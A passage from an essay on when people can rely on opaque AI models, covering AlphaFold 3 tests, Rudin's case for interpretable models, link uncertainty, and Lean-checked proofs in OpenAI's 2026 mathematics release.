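Nobody is trying to trick a program that predicts the shapes of molecules, but its users may still ask about unusual cases. In 2025, Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill published a test of four programs, including AlphaFold 3, a successor to AlphaFold2, that predict how a protein and a small molecule, such as a drug, fit together. The small molecule usually sits in a pocket on the protein, where attraction between its atoms and the amino acids lining the pocket holds it in place.

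The researchers altered the pocket where a human enzyme holds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. In one version, they replaced the amino acids lining the pocket with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of what holds ATP in place. In another, they used phenylalanine, which is bulky enough that it should fill the pocket. The programs still mostly placed ATP in its usual position, sometimes with overlapping atoms. This suggests that they relied heavily on resemblance to proteins in their training data and had not learned the general physics of binding.

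The phenylalanine version is the more convincing test. Nobody had measured the altered enzymes in a laboratory, and ATP might conceivably still bind weakly to a pocket lined with glycine, but it can't occupy the same space as phenylalanine's atoms. The alterations were far more drastic than those in most natural proteins, so the test doesn't show that the programs predict poorly in ordinary use. It does matter to a chemist who wants to know whether a mutation will stop a drug from binding, because the programs seemed not to account for that sort of change.

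AlphaFold2 had earlier shown what looks like the opposite weakness. *AF2-Mutation* (2023) searched for small changes to a protein's sequence that would change the predicted structure as much as possible. Replacing only a few amino acids was sometimes enough to change the prediction significantly. This evidence is less clear, because a small mutation can change a protein's actual shape, and the search measured how far the prediction moved, not how far it was from the true structure.

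### Using a simple model instead

If opaque models can fail in ways their records don't reveal, one response is to avoid them when the stakes are high, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019. Many organisations use an opaque model and then build a second, simpler model to explain its decisions. Rudin points out that the explanation can't match the opaque model in every case, because it would then be the same model and people could use it instead. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and people won't know which ones.

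She also denies that people usually have to give up accuracy to get a model they can follow. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will commit further crimes. Its formula is secret, and it can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin's group found a rule that predicted arrests within two years about as well. It predicts an arrest if the person is any of these:

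- a man aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three previous offences

A defendant can check this rule for errors and object to it, for example on the grounds that it treats young men differently from young women.

Rudin has a general reason to expect such rules to exist. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. The fact that different methods can succeed is a reason to distrust networks, since a network's success doesn't show which method it uses, but it is also a reason for optimism, since people can choose a method they understand.

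In the 1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One program produced readable rules, including one that treated asthma as lowering the risk. Patients with asthma had died less often because hospitals had given them intensive care straight away. Anyone who used the rule to decide who could safely go home would have sent away people who needed that care. A neural network was more accurate on the same records, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others like it that nobody could see.

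More testing on the hospital's records would not have revealed the fault, because the rule was true of those records and would have become false only when doctors acted on it. This case supports Rudin's argument well, because people could find the fault by reading the rules.

Her argument is strongest for tables of data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests, and is harder to apply to pixels and words. She and her colleagues have built image networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of it with parts of known examples, and these are nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. But nobody has written a readable set of rules that translates languages or predicts protein structures as well as the best networks do. London had in mind tasks like these, where the alternative to an opaque model is a much worse one.

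### The link between a model and the world

Emily Sullivan, a philosopher of science, thinks that *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it is about, limits what people can learn from the model more than opacity does. She contrasts a network that detects skin cancer from photographs with one that supposedly detects people's sexual orientation from their faces. Doctors have plenty of independent evidence that the appearance of a mole is related to cancer. There is no comparable evidence about faces and sexual orientation, and a complete list of the second network's weights would not supply it. That network might be using hairstyles or the way people pose.

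Crook and Kästner distinguish between understanding a model and using it to understand something else. A simple formula for estimating arm movements from brain activity is easy to understand but misrepresents what the brain does. A complicated network might eventually teach neuroscientists more, if they can interpret it. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta is less hopeful, because the network's equations, even written out in full, would have many more terms than the simple formula.

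Sullivan writes mainly about what scientists can understand with a model, but her point also applies to reliance. Link uncertainty describes the danger better than opacity does, but sometimes people can find out how uncertain the link is only by looking inside the network. The pneumonia network seemed to have a strong link to the disease through the lungs, but it relied on the metal tokens instead.

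### Guesses that people can check

For some purposes neither problem matters much. The philosopher Eamon Duede distinguishes between using a network to discover something and using it to justify a belief. In one of his examples, mathematicians working with DeepMind trained a network to predict one property of a knot from several others, then examined which of the others most influenced its predictions. That led them to suspect a formula. Their first version was false, but they corrected it and proved the new version themselves. They believe the theorem because of the proof, which doesn't depend on the network.

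A biologist can likewise treat a predicted protein structure as a suggestion about which experiment to do next. The experiment's result doesn't depend on how the network made its prediction, even if the network relies on features for which nobody yet has a concept, as in Boge's Actually Smart Hans Problem. A bad suggestion wastes her time, which can be expensive, but it doesn't give her a false belief. But if predictions become so convenient that she stops doing the experiments, the network's prediction is her only justification for her belief.

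### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the clearest example of a field where people can check an output without knowing how it was produced. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its proof checker goes through every step and rejects any that doesn't follow, whether a mathematician or a network wrote the proof.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it has not released. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. The company's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, says that many of the proofs have Lean versions. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*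 (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have them.

A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing some of the proofs. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that the company found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae's later article credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

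The model's record is therefore irrelevant to the results in the release that have Lean proofs, but for the others, readers have to rely on it or check the argument themselves. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. If each family answers one problem, the model produced something publishable for about 9% of the problems. That figure doesn't measure how often the published proofs are wrong, but anyone judging the model by its record needs to know its failures as well as its successes.

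### Did Lean check what people meant?

A Lean proof establishes only the statement written in Lean. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a simple example. Suppose someone asks an AI to translate "there are infinitely many odd numbers" into Lean, and it writes "there are infinitely many prime numbers" instead. Lean will accept a correct proof of the second statement without any sign that the translation was wrong.

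Mistakes in definitions can be harder to notice. One of their examples is essentially to let *n* be the smallest whole number, counting from 0, that isn't the sum of two such numbers. No such number exists, because every whole number is the sum of itself and 0. But Lean, by convention, defines the smallest member of an empty set of these numbers as 0. If a text then discusses 1/(*n* + 1), it refers to something that doesn't exist, while its Lean version proves true statements about the number 1.

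The written proof can also be wrong when the Lean proof is right. The three mathematicians took the true statement that

*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and gave GPT-6 Astra a proof based on the wrong factors, (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². The mistake is easy to see at *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1 and the supposed factorisation equals −1. Asked to turn this argument into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Someone who took this as confirmation of the written proof would have learned a false factorisation.

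They found a subtler mismatch between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for a flowing liquid can break down. At one step, the paper's estimate needs four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest estimate in the Lean code needs five, so it is weaker. At another step, the paper and the code use different bounds and arguments. They make no claim about whether the paper is correct. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two separate proofs.

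How much a mismatch matters depends on what the reader wants. Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true has to check that the Lean statement and all the definitions behind it mean what they should, and that the code adds no assumptions and never uses the keyword that lets Lean skip a missing proof. She can ignore the rest. But Lean's check isn't enough for someone who wants to reuse a step from the written paper or learn why the theorem is true. Infobae reports that one mathematician could not understand the manuscript about one of his own favourite problems.

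Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can always detect definitions that refer to nothing, even one that could solve the halting problem (whether an arbitrary program will ever stop). This rules out a perfect automatic translator. The result is less worrying for a mathematician considering a single theorem, because it concerns all possible definitions, and a theorem's statement is usually far shorter than its proof.

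But someone does have to read the formal statements to check that they match the originals. In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. The project relied mainly on other AIs to judge whether the translations were faithful. A Lean user examined one book, in which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and reported that he couldn't find a single formalised statement without a fatal error.

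OpenAI's next large claim is harder to trust because outsiders can't yet check it. In late October 2026 the company said that the model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in physics. It has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until the proof is published, outsiders have only the model's track record and the company's word to go on.

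### When does reliance need interpretation?

People least need to interpret a network when they can check each of its answers more easily than they could produce it. A forager can't easily check a network's identification of a mushroom without asking an expert or eating it. The owners of a vault can't check whether their diamond is still inside if a thief has fooled every sensor they have. In such cases people have to trust the network's process, so they need evidence that its answers depend on the mushroom's species or the diamond's location rather than on something that usually accompanies it.

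A network's record can justify relying on it as long as new cases resemble the old ones. When conditions change, people need a reason to think that whatever the network relies on will still predict the right answer. Testing the network in many different hospitals, for instance, can provide such a reason without anyone looking inside it. Without such a reason, the record may no longer apply. Using the network can also change conditions, as it would have done if doctors had followed its predictions and sent pneumonia patients with asthma home.

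Rare failures with terrible results are a problem even when conditions stay the same. Suppose the forager's network has passed 3,000 independent tests on ordinary mushrooms. Its failure rate might still be close to 0.1%, which would give her nearly a 10% chance of at least one misidentification over 100 meals. Not every misidentified mushroom would be poisonous, but few people would accept those odds for free mushrooms, even though the same failure rate would be excellent in a program that sorts holiday photographs.

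It may be impossible to run enough trials to rule out very rare failures, but interpretation can suggest where to look for them. If researchers knew that a network used the pizza method for addition, they could start by testing pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. Someone who had understood how KataGo judged whether a ring of stones was safe could have set up a few ring-shaped positions and found the fault in an afternoon.

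An interpretation can do this job only if it has itself passed tests, since a wrong one would send people to look in the wrong places and might falsely reassure them. Often no such interpretation will be available. The forager can then use the network to narrow down the possibilities and ask an expert before she eats anything, or keep to species with no dangerous lookalikes. A hospital can use a simpler model, or use the network only on patients and scanners like those in its tests and have a doctor review its recommendations. If none of these is possible and a mistake could kill someone, a long record of success isn't a good enough reason to use the network.
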